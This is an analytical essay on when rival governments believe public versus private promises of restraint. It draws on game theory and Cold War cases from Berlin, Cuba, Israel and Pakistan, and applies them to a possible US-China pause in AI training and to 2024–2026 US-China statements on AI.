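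A public threat can fail even when the target finds it more believable than a private threat that would succeed, because giving way in public can humiliate the target's leader. As a simplified example, suppose the target would lose 12 from a war, 5 from meeting the sender's demands, and nothing from resisting a bluff. If the threat is private, the target should give way once it sees more than about a 42% chance that the sender would fight (5 / 12). If the threat is public, humiliation adds 4 to the loss from giving way, so the chance has to exceed 75% (9 / 12). A private threat that the target thinks is 50% likely to be genuine would therefore succeed, while a public threat that it thinks is 70% likely to be genuine would fail and might lead to war.

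A private threat can be better for both sides, because the sender gets what it wants without fighting and the target's leader avoids war and humiliation.

A promise of restraint can humiliate a rival only if it asks for something, but a government willing to pause will often want its rival to pause too. If a president announces that the United States will wait six months and calls on China to do the same, Chinese leaders who agree may seem to be taking orders from Washington. They might refuse a pause that they would have accepted in a closed meeting.

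Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to the rival, but its leaders would lose 4 by appearing to follow a foreign government. They would accept a private invitation but refuse a public one, which would leave them with a net loss of 1. Publicity can also make a rival more likely to accept, because other countries may blame a government that turns down a reasonable offer. If the rival would lose 2 from that blame, it would accept the public invitation, since losing 1 is better than losing 2. It would still be worse off than with a private invitation, and it might resent the government that put it in this position.

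The two governments could avoid some of this by agreeing privately and announcing their pauses on the same day, so that neither appeared to follow the other. A government could also announce its own pause without mentioning the rival, but it would have no promise of restraint in return.

### One announcement or two conversations

A second audience can affect what a government says even if nobody would punish it for breaking its word. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't. The speaker can talk to each listener privately or to both at once, but his claims are cheap talk that nobody can verify. Each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares what both do.

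A speaker's private message to one listener can be fully informative only if he would not gain by lying to her, whatever the truth is. When he makes a public declaration to two listeners, he considers its combined effect, so a large gain from being honest with one can outweigh a smaller gain from deceiving the other.

In the invented examples below, a government knows whether it will pause its AI training or race ahead. Each number is the government's gain or loss from telling the truth instead of lying.

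| Example | Listener | Government that will pause | Government that will race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rival | +5 | −3 |
| A | Legislators who want to race | −2 | +4 |
| A | Both at once | +3 | +1 |
| B | Rival | +3 | +1 |
| B | Voters who oppose a pause | −5 | +5 |
| B | Both at once | −2 | +6 |

In example A, a government speaking only to the rival says it will pause, whatever it plans, because it wants the rival to slow down. A government speaking only to the legislators says it will race, because it wants their money, so neither listener learns anything. But a government that has to give both the same message does best by telling the truth. If it plans to race, the money it would lose by announcing a pause is worth more to it than the rival's trust. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their examples include a politician who faces liberal and conservative constituents.

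In example B, the government would be honest with the rival in private. One that plans to race gains a little by saying so, perhaps because pretending otherwise would lead to requests for inspections that it would have to refuse. In public, voters hear the message too, and a government that plans to pause would lose so much by admitting it to them that it says it will race. Every government therefore makes the same announcement, and the rival learns nothing from it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public might be left with "only vacuous posturing."

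Posturing of this kind may be one reason *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* found public statements noisier than private ones in the Berlin Crisis documents.

Example A depends on the government telling everyone the same thing in public and in private. If officials could announce a pause on Friday and privately tell legislators on Saturday that they didn't mean it, the government would get both the rival's trust and the money. A rival should therefore trust a public promise more if the people who would dislike it seem to believe it. If AI companies cancel chip orders after the announcement, that is better evidence than the speech, but if they carry on as before, the rival has reason to wonder what officials told them in private.

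In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener privately would also be honest with both together. This result can fail when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found such cases, where private messages inform the listeners but no public message is credible. Real cases could easily be of this kind, since a government might be ready to pause fully, to pause only its military projects or not to pause at all.

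A government may also prefer to say nothing, even when people would believe an honest announcement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If he announces it, the other will leave, but if he stays silent, both may stay in the hope of getting it. Similarly, a government might want its rival to think a pause is likely enough that it holds off on an emergency program, while its own companies think a race is likely enough that they keep investing. The government would lose one of these benefits if it made its plans clear.

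Farrell and Gibbons did not settle what a listener should conclude when someone chooses to say something privately that he could have said publicly. For Zhou, the answer depended on whether Nixon's troubles at home were real. In example B, a private promise to pause is believable because the same government would have a good reason not to make it in public. In example A, a government that insists on speaking privately may want to tell the legislators something else.

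### Monitors, officials and common knowledge

A public promise lets more people recognize a breach. An engineer who heard about a secret training run would not know that it broke a confidential assurance to another government, but would recognize a breach of a promise the president had made on television, and might tell a journalist. A public promise would therefore add to the costs of secrecy that *Costly Concealment* describes, because more of the people carrying out a hostile policy would see it as a broken promise. Monitors with no ties to the rival, such as researchers who track data center construction, could also watch for violations.

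A government's officials need to know about a promise in order to keep it. Nixon told so few people about his promise to Zhou that an official who dealt with Taiwan could have unknowingly acted against it. A public pledge reaches every ministry and company at once and makes it harder for anyone to claim ignorance. But it is not a legal order, so a company could still ignore it.

A public announcement creates what game theorists call common knowledge: everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose ten governments would each restrain their own AI companies if they expected the others to do the same, and all are waiting to see what the United States does. If Washington sent each of them a confidential letter promising a pause, all ten would know about the promise, but each would have to guess whether the other nine knew and might hold off for that reason. After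 a televised announcement, they wouldn't have to guess who had heard the promise, although they might still disagree about whether to believe it.

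## Which promises have rival governments believed, and were they kept?

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to leave West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. He let the deadline pass and issued a second ultimatum in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other from 100 yards apart. American officials tried throughout these years to judge how far the Soviet Union would go, and nearly all of their documents on Berlin are now public. Katagiri and Min used these documents to compare actions, public statements and private statements in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*.

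### Berlin, 1958 to 1963

The comparison required evidence of each kind of signal and of how the White House reacted.

| Evidence | Where it came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Classified cables to the State Department, mostly from Bonn, Moscow and Berlin | 3,977 documents |
| Public statements | Soviet broadcasts and press releases that an American monitoring service translated | 10,715 documents |
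| American judgments | White House papers in two presidential libraries | 3,726 documents |
| Hostile actions | *The New York Times* | 91 events |

Katagiri and Min defined resolve as willingness to use force over Berlin. They split the documents into passages of about 300 words, read roughly 1,900 of them, and marked those containing threats of armed conflict or of closing routes into West Berlin. In the White House papers, they marked passages where officials seemed to perceive such a threat. They then used a statistical model to identify words typical of the marked passages and estimate how likely each remaining passage was to belong with them. They counted vague threats as well as ultimatums. One public statement from August 1961 read, "Those who raise their arms against us will be destroyed on their own territory."

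To find actions, the researchers searched more than 14,000 newspaper articles about Berlin for words such as "seize" and "raid," then read the 1,601 that contained at least one. Of the 91 hostile acts they found, 81 involved stopping or detaining military convoys and transports. The others were seven nuclear or missile tests, the building of the Wall, a blockade and the shooting down of a plane.

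They then counted the signals and the White House papers that expressed worry in each of 300 weeks. They took it as evidence that threats had an effect if such papers became more common when threats did. The next table gives results from their April 2018 manuscript for statements by high-ranking Soviet officials. The figures allow for American elections, the change of president in 1961 and other disputes between the two countries.

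| One additional signal | Extra worried papers at once | Extra worried papers in the long run | Long-run change from the weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.11 | 0.29 | 12% |
| Private threat | 0.05 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Public threat | 0.03 | 0.07 | 3% |

By these estimates, it took three or four hostile acts, or seven or eight private threats, to add one paper expressing worry to the files. The estimate for public threats is about 14, but it is so uncertain that they may have had no effect.

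The estimates fall in the same order in all four versions of the main model, but the gaps between them are less certain. Neither gap is statistically significant for high-ranking officials in a rough calculation that uses the manuscript's standard errors and treats the estimates as independent. The evidence that private threats had some effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they had more effect than public ones.

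The finding that private messages were more precise is firmer. The model scored each passage from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to express resolve. Among high-ranking officials, these scores varied more for public statements (variance 0.029) than for private ones (0.019). Public statements still varied more in the tense months from June to November 1961, when one might expect a government to make its threats especially clear. Private statements were also more threatening on average.

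Katagiri and Min attribute the variation in public statements to the number of audiences each statement has to address. Kennedy valued private letters because they avoided this problem. In October 1961 he wrote to Khrushchev that their correspondence could be free of Cold War polemics because they would be writing only to each other.

A paper that expresses worry is harder to interpret. One of the White House passages that the researchers cite as an example of perceived resolve mostly recounts what Khrushchev had said in a private conversation. Such a paper shows that the White House had noticed his words, but not that anyone there believed them. Embassy cables also go to officials whose job is to read them, while most of the 10,715 public statements probably never reached a senior official.

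Actions can be hard to interpret too. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. According to the historical accounts that Katagiri and Min cite, the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

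The study's design makes it hard to extend its results from threats to promises of restraint. A sincere assurance and a remark about trade could both receive a low score. The data include only hostile actions, and a government that holds back often does nothing a newspaper would report. The White House also had more reason to record signs of danger, since missing one could be disastrous, than signs that the Soviet Union might be harmless. Finally, the study covers only how Americans judged Soviet signals, and Soviet leaders may have judged American promises quite differently.

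### What leaders notice and what agencies count

The White House papers combine the views of people who may have been looking at different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines political leaders and intelligence agencies separately. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union.

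Her explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that people focus on the evidence their experience and jobs make easiest to use. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they have met. They also tend to interpret new evidence in line with what they already believe. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time tracking a rival's weapons, so they tend to infer its intentions from those weapons.

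In September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Adolf Hitler during the crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler privately assured him that Germany would not take the rest of the country if they settled that dispute. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some cabinet members doubted this because Hitler had broken earlier promises. Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia six months later.

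Britain's military chiefs drew their conclusions from German rearmament instead. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Britain was at war with Germany by September 1939. Although the chiefs had avoided Chamberlain's mistake, counting weapons had misled them about when war would come.

In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet forces would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him. Gorbachev publicly confirmed the decision the following February, and the withdrawal began that spring. The last troops left in February 1989, some months later than Shevardnadze had promised.

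Reagan, who met Gorbachev at four summits, came to consider him almost a friend. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had less contact with Soviet leaders and began with a darker view of them. Weinberger still thought the Soviet Union had aggressive aims after it had agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and withdrawn from Afghanistan. Until mid-1989, American intelligence estimates still described Gorbachev's foreign policy as a change of tactics, partly because Soviet forces were still modernizing.

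The intelligence agencies knew that the president had evidence they lacked. Stansfield Turner, who headed the CIA under Carter, said he had to accept that a president who had just met Brezhnev might understand him better than the analysts did.

A government that makes a promise in private may convince the other leader but not that leader's intelligence agencies. Leaders can't reliably judge sincerity from a vivid meeting, since Hitler and Shevardnadze both made a good impression. Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge whose assessments were correct. She also excluded public statements that could create audience costs, so her cases don't show whether those leaders would have trusted a public promise less.

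### Cuba, 1962

On 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, his brother Robert, the attorney general, went to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) records that he complained of Soviet "duplicity." About six weeks earlier, Dobrynin had told him that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and would be none. The Soviet news agency TASS had said much the same publicly, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had then repeated the denial in substance to the president in person.

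The private and public Soviet denials were both false. Together with the intelligence available at the time, they had led President Kennedy to assure Americans that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. Khrushchev made the public denial even though it should have been riskier, since the whole world would know if the lie was exposed.

Dobrynin told Robert Kennedy that, as far as he knew, there were still no missiles in Cuba. He may have believed this; Kennedy thought he seemed extremely concerned. A government can pass on a lie through an envoy who doesn't know the truth, so an envoy's sincerity is weak evidence of the government's intentions.

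The settlement that ended the Cuban missile crisis included a public promise and a secret one. In a letter of 27 October 1962, President Kennedy offered assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles under United Nations supervision and sent no more. Khrushchev accepted the next day. The American promise restricted Kennedy's freedom to overthrow Fidel Castro by invasion, but the conditions he attached left him some of that freedom.

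Kennedy announced on 20 November, at *The President's News Conference* (1962), that he was lifting the naval quarantine of Cuba. He said there would be peace in the Caribbean if all offensive weapons left Cuba and stayed out, under adequate verification, and if Cuba did not export communist aggression. Castro refused to allow inspections, so the United States could always argue that its conditions remained unmet. Kennedy wrote the next day, in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that nobody need fear an invasion "while matters take their present favorable course."

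Khrushchev believed the American promise not to invade Cuba enough to act on it, but he wanted a firmer one. By 11 December the missiles and bombers had gone, and he asked Kennedy to register the pledge with the United Nations without the new reservations. In correspondence published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had already shown it had kept its word by removing its weapons, while no single event could prove that the United States had kept its promise never to invade. He also hoped that the pledge would outlast Kennedy's presidency.

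The United States never invaded Cuba. It kept working against Castro by other means, and Kennedy approved a new sabotage program in June 1963. Khrushchev had asked Washington not to support any forces that might intend to invade, but Kennedy's offer the next day mentioned only an invasion.

By 1970 even officials in Washington were unsure exactly what the two sides had agreed. In a memorandum prepared that August in Kissinger's name, his staff collected extracts from the 1962 letters and described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down." A handwritten note on one copy reads "Not going to Pres.," according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*.

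Within weeks, a dispute arose about construction at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos, which the Americans suspected was for a Soviet submarine base. Dobrynin asked whether Washington thought the Soviet Union had violated the understanding. In the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger reports calling the question legalistic, though he thought the construction was a violation. He said that if the Soviet ships left, the United States would treat the matter as a training exercise. He could make that offer easily because the exchange was private.

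The secret promise was more specific. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. Khrushchev wanted this in writing. In a private note to the president, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he said he understood how delicate it would be to discuss the missiles openly.

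Robert Kennedy returned the letter on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), he confirmed the understanding but said a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word instead, and reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some troops from Thailand.

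The National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) is Robert Kennedy's own account of the same meeting, in which he says he told Dobrynin that there could never be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases. The memorandum was for Dean Rusk, who by Dobrynin's account already knew about the understanding, so Robert Kennedy probably wrote the denial to protect himself in case others read it. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the bargain. Historians who trusted only the memorandum would have concluded that there was no promise.

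This was a shared secret of the kind Yarhi-Milo describes, because Moscow could have embarrassed the Kennedys by revealing it. But the earlier Soviet lies also affected the two sides' dealings. Dobrynin reported Robert Kennedy's remark that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion even into confidential channels. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions from Moscow because he thought refusing would weaken the promise.

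The Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, so removing them did little to weaken the United States militarily. The harm was mainly to its relations with its allies. The Turkish defense minister worried about his country's confidence in the United States (National Security Archive, 2023). To win over the Turkish military, Washington reversed planned cuts in aid, agreed to deliver fighter-bombers early and sent a missile submarine to visit the port of Izmir. It also withdrew its Jupiters from Italy, which Robert Kennedy had not promised to do, so that the withdrawal from Turkey would attract less attention.

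The last missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month later than Robert Kennedy had promised. Most of the people who removed the missiles did not know about the promise. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put an official named John McNaughton in charge and told him not to ask why. An ordinary order was enough to keep officials who did not know about the promise from breaking it, which was not true of Nixon's promise to Zhou.

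Soviet leaders could check for themselves whether the missiles had gone, and they too kept the bargain secret. According to the National Security Archive, Khrushchev described it in memoirs published in 1974, but called the American pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were obsolete. His comment suggests that a promise can help settle a crisis even when its recipient sees little military value in it.

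Framel studied both leaders' signals during the crisis and concluded that each thought the other's private messages were closer to his real views than his public ones were. Both men knew that private messages could be bluffs. Framel did not find that one channel consistently outweighed the other.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States was renouncing biological weapons, would dispose of its stocks, and would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The following February he extended the promise to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. He made both declarations publicly and did not wait for the Soviet Union to promise anything in return.

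Under Nixon, the United States gave up the germ weapons it had been developing since the Second World War. But Nixon and his advisers thought a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little need of them, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than it appeared. A Soviet official could reasonably have concluded from Nixon's announcement that Americans considered germ weapons useless, and learned little about how the United States would treat a weapon it valued.

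The secret order that Nixon signed that day, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, also made an exception for research into the offensive uses of biological agents that was needed to design American defenses. The exception was sensible, since nobody can develop a vaccine without handling the pathogen, but it meant that a laboratory doing permitted research would look much like one developing weapons.

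After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet government dropped its demand that any treaty banning them also cover chemical weapons. This concession, made in March 1971, opened the way for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists built a far larger secret program. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had hidden their weapons work better.

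The United States may have encouraged this disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI used double agents around this time to make Moscow think a secret American biological program was continuing. If he is right, Soviet intelligence was receiving private information that seemed stolen and contradicted a true public declaration, and spies generally trust stolen information more than speeches. Still, it is hard to know whether the Soviet program grew because officials distrusted Nixon or because they wanted the weapons anyway.

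The United States largely kept its promise to give up biological weapons and had destroyed its stocks by 1973. In 1975, Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. Congress took five years to learn about that breach, so a foreign government could hardly have been certain there were no others.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it by running a secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. The Soviet promise was as public as Nixon's and was also legally binding, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

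### Israel, 1969

On 26 September, two months before his announcement about biological weapons, Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone at the White House. No record of their conversation is public, so historians have reconstructed the understanding they reached from papers written before and after the meeting. By their account, Israel would not test nuclear weapons or announce that it had them. The United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would end its visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

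The understanding was private, but it rested on Israel's long-standing public pledge that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Declassified papers show that the American and Israeli governments knew they interpreted "introduce" differently. In November 1968, when Israel was about to buy American fighter aircraft, its ambassador, Rabin, told the Pentagon official Paul Warnke that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or advertised it. American officials wanted the pledge to rule out even possessing one.

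Israel gave up whatever it might have gained by openly frightening its enemies, and the United States weakened its case for asking other countries to sign the treaty.

American leaders could rely on Israel's promise to keep quiet about nuclear weapons without believing it would refrain from acquiring them. In July 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that the United States would ideally like to prevent Israel from having the weapons, but that its minimum aim might be to keep their existence from becoming an established international fact. By 1974 an intelligence estimate, since declassified, had concluded that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons.

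Israel has kept the narrower promise. It has never announced that it has nuclear weapons or acknowledged a test, although some analysts suspect that a flash an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in September 1979 was an Israeli test. If Nixon had asked for a public promise, Meir would have had to say what "introduce" meant, and they might not have agreed on anything.

### Pakistan in the 1980s

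Pakistan's leader, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, repeatedly assured the Reagan administration that his country's nuclear program was peaceful. American officials became especially concerned about enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium above 5%. Zia and later his prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, assured the United States that Pakistan would respect the limit.

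These exchanges took place through letters, envoys and private meetings. Keeping uranium enrichment below 5% would have denied Pakistan a bomb, at least for a time, but Pakistan gave up nothing immediately by promising this. It risked losing American aid if Washington found out that it had broken the promise. In 1981 the Reagan administration had put together a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion.

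Many American officials did not believe Zia. In 1982 Reagan sent a special envoy, General Vernon Walters, to confront him with intelligence about the program. Zia denied everything. Walters reported that Zia either didn't know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met."

Pakistan did not keep its promise to limit uranium enrichment to 5%. By late 1986 American newspapers were reporting intelligence that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade. The promise was hard to check from outside because it concerned what machines did inside a building, as would a promise not to begin a large AI training run. Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so Pakistan could have stayed close to a bomb even within the limit.

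But Washington's main difficulty was its reliance on Pakistan rather than ignorance. The United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance, and punishing Zia might have ended that cooperation. A 1985 American law, the Pressler Amendment, made aid depend on an annual presidential certification that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan continued to certify this. President George H. W. Bush stopped in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and most aid ended. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

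### What a breach would have looked like

The cases differ greatly in how easily anyone could see whether a government had broken its promise.

| Promise | Channel | What would have shown a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will not invade Cuba | Public | An invasion, visible at once | Kept |
| The United States will remove its missiles from Turkey | Secret | Missiles still standing at known sites | Kept, about a month late |
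| The United States will give up biological weapons | Public | Evidence from inside a laboratory | Largely kept, but Soviet scientists doubted it |
| Israel will not test or announce nuclear weapons | Secret | A test or a statement | Kept, as far as is known |
| Pakistan will not enrich uranium above 5% | Private | Samples or reports from inside a plant | Broken |

The governments kept all three promises whose breach would have been easy to see, one public and two secret. The other two had different outcomes, and neither promise alone settled the doubts of the people it was meant to reassure. In this small group, how easy a breach would be to see is a better guide to which promises a rival could trust than whether the promise was public or secret.

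A government's desire for the weapon, rather than visibility, could explain much of this pattern. The United States had little use for its missiles in Turkey and may never have wanted to invade Cuba, so it might have kept those promises even if nobody could have checked. It also largely gave up biological weapons when it could have hidden them. Pakistan, by contrast, badly wanted a bomb because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

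Governments also choose what to promise. Israel's promise was easy to check because it didn't cover whether Israel had nuclear weapons, which was much harder to verify. If the two governments had insisted on a promise not to build them, Washington would have needed regular access to Dimona, and its visits there had already failed to settle the question.

Israel and Pakistan were American partners, so their promises are weaker evidence about how rivals behave. A partner may accept a doubtful promise because it needs the relationship. American officials found strong evidence that Pakistan had broken its promise, but they had a reason not to act on it because they needed Pakistan's help in the war in Afghanistan. Zia could count on that for as long as the war continued.

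## What have the United States and China said about AI in public and in private?

The United States and China have disclosed no promise about AI as easy to define as General Zia's promise to limit uranium enrichment to 5%, and most of what they have disclosed isn't a promise of restraint. Some of it is an offer to share information, and some is only an agreement to talk. A warning about an AI accident could help the other government protect itself, but both countries would remain free to train whatever models they liked.

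| Date | Occasion | What the governments disclosed about AI | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Each side's description of the discussion | Talks only |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Restraint |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | The governments will hold a dialogue | Agreement to talk |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He in New York | The United States proposed warnings about AI incidents | Offer to share information |
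| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for incidents, and a dialogue in November | Agreement to share information and talk |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent's speech | The two sides expect to compare testing methods | Offer to share information |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions | Restraint, by the American account |

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

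American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was closed, and each side published its own account. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement, and neither announced any promises.

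When President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima that November, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest public declaration of restraint on record. It probably required little sacrifice, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The wording leaves both countries free to use AI in the steps before the decision, for example to interpret radar warnings of an attack. Outsiders would find a breach hard to detect, because it would happen inside a military command system.

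President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and poultry among the results, but not AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Four days after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

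The American side had so far discussed the subject only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to call for them while the two countries were competing. He also said he had talked with Xi about how far ahead the United States was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would restrict third parties without requiring either government to hold back its own work.

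### Two messages in one week

Quartz (2026) reported in July that five people had told Reuters about the plan for a September meeting on AI. They spoke anonymously because the details were not yet public.

Around 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called their conversation the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

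Trump's public statements that week were much less cooperative. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence," his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is." He added, "That is China's position also," and wrote that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

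On 26 September the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

### What a Chinese analyst could make of it

Roytburg saw the week's events as an early sign that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. A Chinese analyst who agreed would have to decide which of the two to believe.

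Bessent disclosed his offer himself within days, and the White House confirmed the channel that Saturday. If the administration could say this openly, it is hard to explain Trump's statements as a performance for voters and technology companies that hid the real American position. Such a performance would be what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion, where a domestic audience keeps a government from being honest in public. China also did not gain the kind of damaging secret that Yarhi-Milo describes.

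Trump may have meant what he said. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is consistent with what he had told Fox News in May. A government determined to race would still be willing to offer a warning channel, since it would give up no models and might learn about Chinese accidents. Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who already thought that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

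Or the American government may have been divided, with the Treasury wanting more cooperation than the president or other departments did. Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. He later played these down and said all the officials were committed to following Trump's instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the government was divided, the value of Bessent's offer depended on his influence, and China could learn more by seeing who won the next argument in Washington than from the offer.

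Trump and Bessent hardly contradicted each other on restraint, though all of these explanations assume they did. Trump refused new limits on AI, while Bessent offered to warn China when something went wrong, and a government can do both. There was some tension, because Trump had said he wanted to change nothing and a new channel is a change. But there is no public record of an American official offering China that week to delay or forgo any AI work, so an analyst looking for an American promise of restraint had very little to interpret.

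### November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This was still an offer to share information, although a government that adopted stricter tests might delay some models.

Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

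A Chinese analyst would have found it hard to learn much from these events, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the analyst first gave each of the three explanations a one-in-three chance of being true. The middle columns show how likely each event would be under each explanation.

| Explanation | White House confirms the channel | New chip restrictions | Estimate after both |
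|---|---|---|---|
| The private offer is the real position | 90% | 30% | 31% |
| The public words are the real position | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| The government is divided | 40% | 60% | 28% |

Announcing the channel would raise the first estimate to 50%, and the chip restrictions would then lower it to 31%, close to where it began.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no agreement on AI.

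Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint statement. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

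On 20 November Bessent went further, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest thing to a promise of restraint that either government has disclosed since Lima, and it covers far more than nuclear weapons.

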